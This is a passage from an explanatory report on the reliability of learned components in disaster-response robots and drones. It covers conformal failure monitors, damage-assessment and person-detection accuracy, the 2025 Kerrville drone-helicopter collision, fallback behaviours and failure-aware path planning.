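This works because the score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The run sets off the alarm only if its score is in the top five, which happens 5 per cent of the time.

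The method also works with fewer runs, but a 5 per cent limit requires at least 19. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses that limit with 19 successful runs per task, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores. With fewer runs, even the highest recorded score would be too low to support the limit.

The limit is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate for a threshold set from one such collection will typically fall between about 2 and 9 per cent. With 19 runs, the rate has roughly a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 10 per cent. The limit also applies to a whole run of the calibrated length, so a mission ten times as long would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms in the ten stretches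 were independent.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't guarantee that the alarm will catch one. A monitor that ignored the camera and gave each run a random score, if calibrated in the same way, would meet the 5 per cent limit exactly but catch only 5 per cent of failures. A better score can catch far more, but engineers have to test it on failures to establish that, and results on known kinds of failure may be a poor guide to how well it catches new ones.

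The limit on false alarms may also no longer hold when new runs differ from the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that this can happen when the environment or the operator's behaviour changes, hardware wears or sensors drift. In a collapsed building, nearly every run will differ. The monitor might then sound constantly, until the operator ignores it, or stay silent because the new danger happens to produce an ordinary score.

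FIPER's results show that conformal thresholds are useful but limited. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1 to 10 per cent.

| Threshold in FIPER | Carries the false-alarm guarantee | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
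|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying during the run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Conformal, constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Simpler limit set separately for each moment | No | 91% | 35% |

Römer and colleagues use the version that caught 91 per cent of failures for their main comparison. It beat four other monitors on overall accuracy, but it also flagged more than a third of the runs that would have succeeded. The versions with a guarantee raised fewer false alarms but missed 28 to 41 per cent of failures.

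Even those versions flagged more than 10 per cent of successful runs, the highest limit. The mathematics covers only successes under the original conditions. In some tests the team had deliberately changed object sizes and starting positions, and the robot sometimes succeeded anyway, so the result doesn't contradict the mathematics. The calibration sets for the two physical tasks also held only ten runs each, and the team used the same runs to train and calibrate the monitor, which the strict proof doesn't allow.

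For a rescue robot, missing a failure may be worse than stopping unnecessarily. Römer and colleagues also tried raising the alarm when either signal was too high. With the varying conformal threshold, this caught 98 per cent of failures but flagged 82 per cent of successful runs, and a robot that interrupted that many good searches would be of little use.

### Finding the unfamiliar part of the picture

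An alarm is more useful if it shows where the problem is. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) gave learned navigation models a monitor that detects unfamiliar images and marks the unfamiliar part. They retrained the model so that its internal summaries of familiar images stay close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The further a new image's summary lies from that distribution, the higher its score. If the score exceeds a conformal threshold, the software traces which regions of the image contributed most to it.

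Programmed rules determine the robot's response. The software divides the image into left, centre and right. If the unfamiliar region is on the right, the robot turns left, and if it is on the left, the robot turns right. Otherwise, the robot backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks a person for help.

Wang and colleagues tested InFeR on a Spot robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. With a model called DECISION, InFeR detected every blacked-out camera and correctly asked for help. It detected every dead end and handled 95 per cent of them properly. When clutter had trapped the robot but a way out existed, the robot recovered in 75 per cent of trials. Some attempts failed because the software marked the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the trap.

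Locating the problem clearly helped InFeR recover when something suddenly appeared close to the robot. InFeR detected 18 of 20 such cases and recovered in 17. A "blind" version that detected the same number but chose its response at random recovered in 11. InFeR also completed a 300-metre route from an indoor plaza through a park without human help, recovering along the way when it encountered a railing unlike anything in its training data.

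One limitation of these results is that Wang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on short segments cut from longer drives. They argue that the segments meet the method's assumptions because they don't overlap. But neighbouring segments of one drive share the same light, place and camera, so engineers may learn less about new conditions from them than the number of segments suggests.

The researchers also chose the types of failure in advance. A blacked-out camera was an out-of-distribution input for the navigation model, but the researchers had foreseen it, knew what a good response would be and wrote rules for it. Backing up, for instance, is sensible in a park, but it assumes the way back is still open. The same assumption left one of CERBERUS's robots stuck in the final.

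## A learned damage-assessment model at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

When a learned model misreads a drone's photographs, the drone still flies normally, so the error may go unnoticed. A navigation model's failure is easier for the operator to notice because it usually leaves the robot stuck or damaged. In August and September 2024, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, emergency managers in Florida received building-by-building damage labels that a neural network had produced from drone photographs. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first known operational use of machine learning to assess building damage in small-drone imagery. Other teams had already used similar networks on satellite images, for example after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

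The team wanted to deal with the volume of drone imagery. Crews at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, and someone often had to carry the data to the decision-makers, who looked at it a day or more after the flight. A model running near the crew could send a short list of damaged buildings instead, in theory saving at least a day.

### From photographs to damage labels

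State and local agencies decided where to fly, and a Florida task force, FL-UAS1, flew the drone. Researchers at Texas A&M University used whatever suitable imagery the flights produced. Conventionally programmed mapping software stitched the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The researchers added building outlines from an existing database, ran the learned model, and inspected all of its output before sending any to emergency managers.

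The model was an Attention UNet. A UNet shrinks an image in stages to take in a wide area, then enlarges it to label each pixel. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second, and the attention part learns how much of it to let through at each point. The software then adds up the pixel results inside each building's outline and gives the building one of five labels, which include "no damage", "minor damage" and "destroyed".

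The images came from drone flights at ten earlier disasters, where 130 annotators had labelled 21,716 buildings. The team trained eight networks on 17,624 buildings from four hurricanes, a volcanic eruption and the Surfside collapse. They tested the networks on the other 4,092, from two different hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. Testing on separate disasters is demanding and sensible, because a deployed model will always face a disaster it was not trained on.

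The Attention UNet performed best and was deployed. It assessed 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene in about 18 minutes of total computing time. As expected, it gave buildings more severe labels after Helene, a much stronger storm, but a model could rank two storms correctly and still mislabel many houses.

### What the accuracy score covers

On the four test disasters, the Attention UNet had a macro F1 score of 0.554. The F1 score for one damage class is

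F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is precision, the share of buildings given that label that deserved it, and R is recall, here the share of buildings deserving the label that received it. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Random guessing scored 0.175. The model had therefore learned something that carried over to new disasters, but it still made many errors. The average also hides which errors it made. A model that often confused minor damage with none could have the same score as one that labelled destroyed houses as intact, which would be much worse for the people inside.

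The labels for the 415 hurricane buildings have no published accuracy score. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) state in *Challenges and Research Directions* that their paper does not assess whether the system was correct, and neither account compares its labels with inspections on the ground. The researchers' own check would have caught absurd results, but it relied on the same aerial pictures the model used, which may not show a flooded ground floor or a cracked wall under a sound roof.

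The test score has the same limitation because it measures agreement with annotators who also worked from aerial images. Earlier research found that such labels can differ from ground-level assessments. Manzini and colleagues say that future versions can't be trusted until this difference is measured. They also have not yet measured whether the labels improved any decision.

The team also trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the system. The practitioners mostly asked whether its output would fit their existing work, and only one question was about how well the model performed. Manzini and colleagues conclude that researchers need measures closer to what practitioners care about, such as faster decisions. That is reasonable, but the questions also suggest that few users would have asked how often the labels were wrong.

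### A poor connection and its side effects

The largest delays came from poor connectivity. Field crews relied on satellite internet and a mobile network for emergency services, and other work took priority over sending pictures. The researchers received imagery about a day after hearing that a crew had collected it, which cancelled out the day the model was supposed to save. Manzini and colleagues recommend taking a suitable computer into the field so that crews don't have to send the images elsewhere.

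The connection also affected the model's output. The crew sent a coarse version of the Dekle Beach imagery so that it would get through quickly. Each pixel covered 25.3 centimetres of ground, compared with 1.65 centimetres at Mayo, the other Helene site. A roof 10 metres square would fill about 1,560 pixels at the Dekle Beach resolution and about 367,000 at the Mayo resolution. The coarse image was an out-of-distribution input, and the researchers judged the model's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution imagery, 82.6 per cent of the labels changed. Testing the model without the radio link would have missed this hazard.

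A third problem was that the building outlines did not always line up with the photographs, so the software could add up pixels from a lawn or road instead of a roof. At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 manual adjustments to realign 46 outlines, which changed 39.1 per cent of the labels.

Neither percentage is an error rate. If two runs disagree about a building, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1 per cent as a loss of performance, but this evidence can't support that claim. The sample was also small, since the percentages correspond exactly to 38 and 18 of 46 buildings.

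The 193 buildings reported for Helene also seem to include those at Dekle Beach, because the reported data volume matches the two sites combined. If so, emergency managers received usable labels for about 147 buildings after Helene, or 369 across both storms.

The fourth challenge was the format of the results. The researchers first sent map files that required specialist software, but the drone operation during Debby had access to only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. The researchers then added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses so that other people could use the results.

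An inspector or homeowner can correct a wrong damage label later, although the error may delay aid. Missing a person is a much harder error to correct, because crews may never return to a sector they believe is empty.

### Finding people in unfamiliar conditions

Learned person detectors can lose much of their recall when flight conditions change, even in clear air. In October 2024, Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues sent drones to search for 78 volunteers on Učka, a mountain in Croatia (*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, 2025). Programmed software chose the route using an estimate of how well the learned detector would work. The team based this estimate on flights in July, when recall was about 0.95 at resolutions between 1.5 and 2.5 centimetres per pixel.

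In October, recall at those resolutions was about 0.7 on the first mission and between 0.37 and 0.51 on the second. The day was foggy, wind spoiled many of the second mission's pictures, and the drones carried some different cameras. The July figure also overstated the detector's performance, because it came from the same set of images the team had used for training, which showed about 28 people who mostly walked along one path.

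Dumenčić's team nevertheless concludes that the experiment validated its search model, because the predicted and actual numbers of people found rose similarly. They could compare these numbers for only one of the five flights. The lower recall in October is a good reason to doubt that the model would be as accurate elsewhere.

Published recall may be too high even when the weather stays the same. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small detector on thermal drone images. The detector found 32.7 per cent of the people when the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, but only 12.3 per cent when the test images came from separate recordings. Venkat and Anjali call this comparison exploratory. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one public version of HERIDAL, a standard set of aerial photographs for mountain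 rescue, were exact copies of training images.

Venkat and Anjali work for the company that funded the study, but they reported that its detector found 10.4 per cent of the people in the separate thermal recordings, while a standard detector found 54.5 per cent.

Other clips show a person in earth-coloured clothes keeping still while lying in the open, sitting by a tree, or half under the canopy. The best detector setting placed this person among its 16 strongest candidates in at most 7.5 per cent of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the figure rose as high as 100 per cent at a height of 90 metres. The clips come from a single site, and because height, pose and cover changed together, the footage can't show how much each one mattered.

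None of these studies tested people partly buried in rubble. The closest comparison is the person half under the canopy, and someone covered in concrete dust would probably look more like the person in earth colours than the one in the vest. Venkat and Anjali do cite an earlier experiment in which a drone found 38 of 42 hidden people by combining thermal images taken along its path to see past foliage. But it flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and a concrete slab doesn't have gaps to see through as foliage does.

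Thermal cameras work in the dark, but warm ground can hide a person. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) shows a summer scene in which surface temperatures ranged from 14.5 to 46°C, so a human body did not stand out. The team tested detectors on 1,988 drone images from rescue operations and exercises. They scored the detectors with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. The best detector trained on older datasets scored 0.31, and the best one trained on the team's own images scored 0.55. These scores don't isolate the effect of heat, because the people in the images were also often only about 10 pixels tall.

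Ordinary cameras have more trouble in low light than in the simulated dust and smoke that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested. When they reduced the light to 4.5 per cent of its original level, which they compare to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. Training on milder darkness raised recall to between 0.06 and 0.19. But on the real night photographs, one retrained detector found only 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining.

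### How an overstated recall reorders a search

When recall is low, a search that finds no one is weaker evidence that a sector is empty, as the earlier dust example showed. If each of 100 sectors has a 30 per cent chance of being occupied, about 30 will be. A drone with a recall of 80 per cent misses 6 of those and reports nothing in 76 sectors, so a sector where it reports nothing has about an 8 per cent chance of being occupied. If its recall is really 40 per cent, it misses 18 and reports nothing in 88, and the chance is about 20 per cent.

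Now suppose that the drone has searched sector A and reported nothing, while B and C are still unsearched:

| Sector | Chance before the flight | Chance after, if recall is 80% | Chance after, if recall is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, searched | 30% | 8% | 20% |
| B, not searched | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| C, not searched | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A commander who believes the 80 per cent figure will send a crew to B, then C, and return to A last. If recall is really 40 per cent, A should still come first, and the commander has used the drone's results to send the crew away from the place where someone is most likely to be trapped.

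The commander can also work out how good the detector has to be before it makes sense to move on. If p is the original chance in the searched sector and q is the chance in the next one, recall must be at least

r = (p − q) / (p(1 − q))

For sectors A and B, this gives a recall threshold of 59 per cent. To choose between them, the commander needs good evidence that recall is above that threshold in the dust or darkness of that flight, but not an exact figure. The calculation assumes that the sectors are equally easy to reach and that survivors in either would need rescue equally urgently.

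False alarms also affect what a blank result means. The search model in *Improved A-Star Search Algorithm for Probabilistic Air Pollution Detection Using UAVs* includes both kinds of error. If β is the chance of missing someone who is there and α is the chance of a false alarm in an empty sector, the chance that a blank sector is occupied is

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α))

With a recall of 40 per cent, β is 0.6. If the detector also raises a false alarm in one empty sector in five, the chance that someone is in A rises from 20 to 24 per cent, because a smaller share of the sectors without an alarm are empty.

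An autonomous drone can make the same mistake as the commander without anyone intervening. The software on Učka estimates the chance that a person remains undetected at each place as

m = m₀ · e^(−c)

where m₀ is the chance before the search and c is the accumulated search effort, which grows faster when the assumed recall is higher. The drone then heads towards places where m is still high. Suppose that c has reached 2 at some spot, so the software thinks only 14 per cent of the original chance remains. If recall there is 0.37 instead of the assumed 0.95, c should be about 0.78, and 46 per cent remains. The drone would leave too early, although its route would look perfectly sensible on a map.

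### Why the operator cannot see the error

An operator can see that a picture is dark or dusty, but could easily misjudge how this affects recall. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added heavy simulated rain to low-altitude images, one detector's recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. On high-altitude images, similar rain lowered recall for the same type of detector from 0.77 to 0.06. They warn that the rain streaks were also larger relative to the people in the high-altitude images, so altitude alone may not explain the difference.

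The detector may also miss people while raising many false alarms. Simulated sun glare on water increased one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 and lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.63. An operator who keeps dismissing false alarms might conclude that the detector is too sensitive and raise its threshold, which would make it miss even more people.

Run-time monitors like those for navigation models might flag the images as unfamiliar, but they wouldn't give the commander a recall figure. The crew can estimate recall by checking whether the detector finds people whose positions they already know. If it finds 8 of 20 searchers in the pictures, recall for them is around 40 per cent, though with so few people the true figure could be between about 19 and 64 per cent. Searchers usually stand upright in bright jackets, so recall for a casualty on the ground is probably lower.

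A real search in 2023 showed the value of this check. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, had disappeared on a mountain trail in Japan, and *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes running a learned detector on drone imagery from the search. The detector repeatedly missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, although it found 84 per cent of the people in the HERIDAL dataset when tested after the search. Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad was in any of the pictures, so without the searchers in them, nobody could have told that the detector was missing people.

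### What human review can fix

Human reviewers are good at removing false alarms. In the Wu-Murad search, one version of the detector flagged 1,522 images and a later version 1,377. Reviewers checked all of them and passed only four to the search team. A separate program flagged another 5,234 images for unusual colours, and the reviewers rejected every one. This spared the searchers thousands of useless leads in steep terrain.

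But reviewers who look only at marked images can't find anyone the detector has missed. The recall of the whole process is then

r = r_detector × r_reviewer

If the detector finds 40 per cent of the people and the reviewer correctly accepts 90 per cent of those, the combined recall is 36 per cent. A blank result for sector A would then leave a chance of about 22 per cent that a person is there, slightly higher than with the detector alone.

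Human review can raise recall indirectly because it lets the team lower the detector's threshold and tolerate more false alarms, but reviewers then have more to check. Even after Venkat and Anjali had a second network rescore a standard detector's candidates, about 0.64 false candidates per frame remained. At two frames a second, that is about 77 a minute from a single drone. If each took ten seconds to check, keeping up would take 13 people. Software could reduce this workload by grouping repeated sightings of the same rock, but the team hasn't measured by how much.

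People could instead look at every image. Büttner and colleagues asked five experienced rescuers and five novices to mark people in 200 thermal images each, with ten seconds per image. All ten did better than the best model, and experience made little difference. The comparison may favour the humans, because the team accepted the participants' marks with only 10 per cent overlap, while the model's main score required 50 per cent.

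The model took about three milliseconds per image. A person spending ten seconds on each image would need 52 hours to look through the 18,759 frames from the Wu-Murad search. Human searchers examined that drone imagery by eye and found no sign of Wu-Murad, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023).

Each participant in the thermal test worked for about half an hour, so the results are weak evidence of how well someone would review pictures at the end of a long shift. Büttner's team knows of no study of mental fatigue in this task, although research on other tasks suggests that attention would decline. Drone crews at Hurricane Ian made most of their recorded errors while handling data after the flight, when much of this review also takes place.

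Checking the damage labels in Florida was manageable because there were only 415 buildings. At ten seconds per building, checking them all would take about 70 minutes, nearly four times as long as the model needed. Checking 20,000 would take more than 55 hours. Manzini and colleagues regard human oversight as the only practical safeguard for now, but they say the system can't keep depending on the research team for it.

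## The 2025 collision between a rescue drone and a helicopter in Kerrville, Texas

On 7 July 2025, three days after deadly floods on the Guadalupe River in central Texas, a small drone and a National Guard Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ingram, a few miles from the city of Kerrville. The helicopter landed safely and nobody was hurt, but the search lost the use of the helicopter. Officials at first blamed an illegal private drone, but three weeks later the city announced that the drone had been part of the official search.

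There is no sign that a learned component contributed to the collision. A pilot was flying the helicopter, and the drone's pilot says he was flying it by hand.

### What happened near Ingram

The first official statement called the collision "entirely preventable" and told the public to keep private drones out of the area. Ewing's *Drone Strikes Rescue Helicopter Amid Texas Flood Response* and many other news reports repeated the claim that the drone was privately operated. The city corrected this claim on 30 July. According to a note now above the original story in KPRC Click2Houston's *‘Entirely preventable’* (2025), witnesses at a legislative hearing on 23 July had identified the drone as an authorised search-and-rescue drone that "had flown too high and stalled".

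The hearing lasted nearly 12 hours. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), legislators also discussed the difficulty of getting first responders onto the same radio channel. The minutes of the Texas House Select Committee on Disaster Preparedness & Flooding (2025) list the subjects and times but not what anyone said about the drone, so this section relies on the city's short summary instead of the testimony itself.

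The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, gave a fuller account, which a blog reproduced as *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025, near Ingram* (2025). The drone was a DJI Mavic 3T belonging to the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police. Two pilots operated it, one at the controls and the other watching the sky and listening to several radio frequencies. An emergency operations centre gave them areas to map, and after each flight they landed the drone and drove to the next area.

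The drone pilot told investigators that software would fly the mapping grid, but that he was still steering the drone to the starting point. Neither pilot saw another aircraft or heard one announce itself. They suddenly lost contact with the drone and then saw the helicopter make an emergency landing. The collision destroyed the drone and substantially damaged the helicopter's tail rotor.

The pilot also described a rule for keeping aircraft apart, which his team had received by word of mouth. Drones were to stay at or below 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and crewed aircraft at or above 400 feet (122 metres) "unless a specific need required going lower".

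The Kerr County Lead's *Drone strikes helicopter carrying Kerrville city officials during flood recovery* puts the collision at 250 feet. If that height is right, and both aircraft measured it from the ground, the drone was 50 feet above its ceiling and the helicopter was 150 feet below its floor. The city's correction mentions only the drone's error. The helicopter may have had permission to fly that low under the exception for a specific need, but it was on a first flight to learn the area, with five city officials on board. The NTSB text gives no account from the helicopter's crew and no probable cause.

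"Stalled" is also hard to interpret. An aeroplane stalls when its wings stop producing enough lift, but a Mavic has four rotors instead of wings. The word could mean that the drone stopped in mid-air, lost power or stopped responding. DroneXL, a drone news site, suggests that the drone was probably above 400 feet and had a faulty altitude control or an operator under pressure, but offers no evidence for either.

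A contributor to the aviation forum thread *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter* claimed the drone was on an automated mapping flight and had begun returning home by itself. This is unconfirmed. The contributor also wrote that the helicopter was undamaged and went straight back into service, which contradicts both the NTSB and the Lead's report that the Army had to fly in replacement parts.

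The claim that the drone was returning home can't be ruled out entirely. Many drones that lose their radio link stop, climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off, and a witness might well describe that as flying too high and stalling. But the city's description would also fit if the pilot had let the drone climb too far. The simplest explanation for the sudden loss of contact is that the helicopter had just hit the drone. A log of the drone's height and flight mode in the last few seconds would probably settle whether it was returning home.

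At first, there was some reason to blame a private drone. Unauthorised drones were a real problem in the area, and the Lead reports that two more appeared after the helicopter landed. In 2017, a hobbyist's drone had hit an Army Black Hawk during a temporary flight restriction he did not know about, according to Fortune (2017). But the DPS team had watched a helicopter come down just after losing its own drone, so someone in the response had reason to doubt the story that same afternoon. The public correction took 23 days. Before then, a forum contributor in *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter Causing Forced Landing* had suggested that the drone belonged to the DPS, but another reader dismissed the idea because the DPS had not admitted to it.

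The delay matters for safety because the two explanations require different remedies. Keeping hobbyists away would not have prevented a collision between two aircraft that both had permission to fly.

### When the fallback has nowhere safe to go

As a fallback, if the DPS teams heard another aircraft in their area, they would lower the drone to 50 feet (15 metres) and wait until the other aircraft had gone. The pilots did this themselves, so it could work only if they noticed the aircraft in time.

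A drone descending at 5 metres a second takes about 9 seconds to get from 200 feet down to 50 feet. If its pilots take 5 seconds to react, a helicopter flying at 50 metres a second (about 97 knots) covers 700 metres before the drone is out of the way. In a winding river valley, a low helicopter may be closer than that when it comes into view. A radio call would give more warning if the helicopter's crew made it on a frequency the drone team was monitoring.

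A robot's automatic fallbacks have the same dependence on a trigger, which is the job of the run-time monitors described for navigation models. They also depend on the robot having somewhere safe to go. Each of the common ones rests on an assumption that a disaster can break:

| Fallback | What has to be true for it to be safe | What can break it in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot's position stays safe and it isn't in the way | Water rises, or the robot is blocking the only passage |
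| Hover | The air around the drone stays clear | A helicopter comes through at the same height |
| Land | The surface below is firm, dry and empty | There is floodwater or a person underneath |
| Return home | The direct route is clear and the launch site is usable | Other aircraft cross the route, or the launch site floods |
| Retrace the route | The way in is still open | Debris has closed the passage |
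| Hand over to a person | The radio works and the person has time to understand the problem | Concrete blocks the signal, or one person is supervising several robots |

Even the DPS teams' simple rule depends on an assumption of this kind. Waiting at 50 feet keeps a drone below most passing helicopters, but riverside trees can be taller than that, and a landing helicopter will descend through 50 feet. Returning home can also fail for teams that move after every flight, because if the software doesn't update the launch position, the drone will fly back to a place where nobody is waiting.

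Handing control to a person is often the best choice when the link works, since a pilot may know about a helicopter that the drone cannot detect. This is impossible when the link is lost, so a robot also needs a fallback that it can carry out alone, and the right one may change during a mission. Over floodwater, a drone with plenty of battery should probably hover before it tries to land. Near a helicopter landing site, landing early in an empty field may be better than climbing to fly home. The crew could choose the fallback for each part of the route before take-off, using what the operations centre knows about other aircraft. Anyone arguing that the robot is safe to send would then need evidence for each choice.

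### Planning so that a failure does less harm

A fallback begins after something has gone wrong, and when a rotor, motor or gripper fails suddenly, there may be no time for one. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the robot's movements beforehand so that a sudden failure would do less damage. They write about household robots, such as one carrying hot water past a person in a hallway. Keeping the robot away from everything it might damage would be simpler but would leave it little room to work.

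Their planner looks for the sequence of positions x₁, x₂ and so on that minimises

Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · Σⱼ Σᵢ P(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | failure) · S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the penalty for each movement, such as its length. The second part is the expected harm if the robot fails at that moment. Each rⱼ is a possible source of damage, either the robot's body, the object it is carrying, or that object's contents. Each eᵢ is a person or thing nearby. P is the chance of harmful contact between the two if the robot fails, S is how bad that contact would be, and w sets how much the planner will lengthen a route to reduce the harm.

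Nguyen's team deliberately excludes the robot's chance of failure from the formula. The team assumes that some failures are inevitable and undetectable, and considers only what the robot would hit if it failed.

To estimate P, the software draws a box around each object and looks at the boxes from above. If the robot's part is higher than the other object, then

P = max(A_overlap / A_r, A_overlap / A_e)

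where A_r and A_e are the areas of the two boxes and A_overlap is the area they share. A block held halfway over a large vase therefore gets a P of 0.5, and a block held to one side of it gets zero.

The team also built FailBench, a physics simulation that can introduce faults while a robot is moving. The faults it currently supports include a joint that shuts down or works loose, a noisy or drifting sensor, and a gripper that fails. The only failure in the published test was a dropped object. A simulated arm had to pick up one object and place it on another, surrounded by things with a severity of 2 or 10. The team compared four paths by simulating each 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance of a drop at a random moment.

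| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total with w = 1 | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the observed results generally agree with the predictions. They agree on the safest path and the most harmful one, and the predictions for paths 3 and 4 were close. But the observed harm on paths 1 and 2 was about 10 and 13 times the prediction. A difference in scale can't explain this, because it would have affected all four paths in the same way. Chance may explain some of it, since each path had only about 15 drops.

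The errors would have changed the decision. With w set to 1, the planner picks path 2, whose total is the lowest by 0.012. Path 3's movement penalty is only 6 per cent higher than path 2's, and its observed harm was one-fourteenth as great. Raising w to 1.2 would have switched the planner to path 3, but nobody could have known that from the predictions alone.

One probable cause is that the box method ignores how an object moves after the arm drops it. The object may keep the arm's sideways speed, bounce or roll. For a drone, the sideways movement would be far too large to ignore. A drone that loses power at 200 feet while flying at 10 metres a second would take about 3.5 seconds to fall and land up to 35 metres ahead. A planner that checked only the ground directly below would let the drone fly towards a group of people until it was almost overhead, even though it could have hit them if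 it lost power up to 35 metres earlier.

Rubble creates a more basic difficulty because the method needs a complete list of what is nearby and how easily each thing could be harmed. A person hidden under a slab isn't on the list, so the method leaves them out of its total. A rescue version could assign each patch of rubble a probability that someone is beneath it and update that probability as the search continues. It should probably also restore the chance of failure, which is much higher in a hot or cluttered void than on a clear floor.

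The idea is still worth applying beyond the household, in disasters, because some of its uses don't need precise figures. A drone with two equally good routes to a mapping area can take the one over empty water instead of the one over a crew. A ground robot can carry a heavy tool low and away from the casualty. For a drone in shared airspace, the most severe collision would usually be with a helicopter, and the planner can account for that only if someone gives it the helicopter's position.

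### Keeping rescue drones and helicopters apart

The usual first measure is a temporary flight restriction, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closes an area to most aircraft. Bandera Bulletin's *FAA restricts airspace over flood search area* describes the Texas restriction as a response to the collision, but the Lead reports that one was already in force. The order makes little difference here, because a restriction keeps out unauthorized aircraft but does not separate those allowed in. Two drone squads nearly collided during the Hurricane Michael response for that reason.

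Separating aircraft by height works better when helicopters are travelling than when they are searching. Wilson (2025), in testimony to the US Senate about drones at the Texas border, gave 600 to 1,800 feet as the typical range for helicopters, but in a flood they descend to land or look at debris. Helicopters also fly low outside disasters. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* covers a December 2023 collision at Daytona Beach, Florida, between a drone and a helicopter flying to a landing site at about 200 to 300 feet. The helicopter pilot saw the drone but could not avoid it. Commercial UAV News describes what appears to be the same drone as flying a mapping mission at 180 feet, which its pilot had flown eight times before.

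Hills make a height limit harder to follow because a small drone typically displays its height above its take-off point. If a crew launches from a bank 100 feet above the river and climbs to a displayed 200 feet, the drone is 300 feet above the water, halfway into the gap meant to separate it from helicopters. Nothing published shows that this happened near Ingram. People may also have been told different limits, since the Lead gives the drones' limit as 150 feet and the DPS pilot gave it as 200.

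Position broadcasting could show each crew where the others are, but drones and helicopters mostly use different systems. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and some small drones can receive the signal and warn their pilots. The FAA generally doesn't let small drones transmit on it, because so many of them would crowd the frequency. Most drones must instead broadcast a short-range identification signal, which people on the ground can pick up but ordinary cockpit equipment does not display. The NTSB text doesn't mention whether the Black Hawk was broadcasting or whether the drone team had a receiver.

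Texas DPS has since fitted a drone detector to one of its helicopters, according to its *DPS Deploys First in the Nation Drone Detection System*. The detector may help DPS crews avoid drones, but the helicopter in this collision belonged to the National Guard. In its 2026 report on the 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner over Washington, the NTSB listed gaps in traffic-awareness technology and separate radio frequencies among the problems. Those aircraft were crewed and flying near a major airport with controllers on duty, whereas a flooded valley usually has neither controllers nor radar coverage.

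The FAA's ordinary rules require small drones to stay below 400 feet and within their pilots' sight, and to give way to crewed aircraft. Police and fire departments can also fly drones as public aircraft, as the DPS did in Kerr County, under conditions the FAA sets for each agency. An agency can request fast approval for an urgent flight that would break those conditions, such as one inside a restricted area. Even when an agency has approval to enter the area, the people running the response decide who flies where.

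A drone and a helicopter also collided at a vehicle race in 2020. The NTSB found that the drone pilot was working alone and knew that helicopters were nearby. DroneXL's *DJI Mavic 2 drone pilot to blame for collision with helicopter* quotes the agency's finding that there was no procedure to separate the aircraft and that the drone pilots were not monitoring the helicopters' frequency. The Texas team had a second pilot, a height rule and several radios, but the rule, at least as its drone pilot described it, included no step for warning drone crews when a helicopter was about to go below 400 feet. An airspace coordinator could require the helicopter's crew to call first and wait for each drone team in the area to confirm that it had landed. The drone teams would lose a few minutes of mapping, and the helicopter could skip the wait if someone in the water needed it immediately.

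## Standard tests for response robots, and how to test against novel obstacles

A rehearsal in which a helicopter dropped below 400 feet without warning would probably have exposed the weakness in the Kerrville drone teams' height rule. The best-known tests for rescue robots, developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published by the standards organisation ASTM International, contain no such surprises. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes them as "not intended to surprise anybody" and recommends practising them. Predictable tests suit a buyer who wants to compare two robots tested years apart in different countries, but they are much less useful for finding out how a robot will cope with an obstacle nobody thought of.

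### From a rescuer's request to a wooden course

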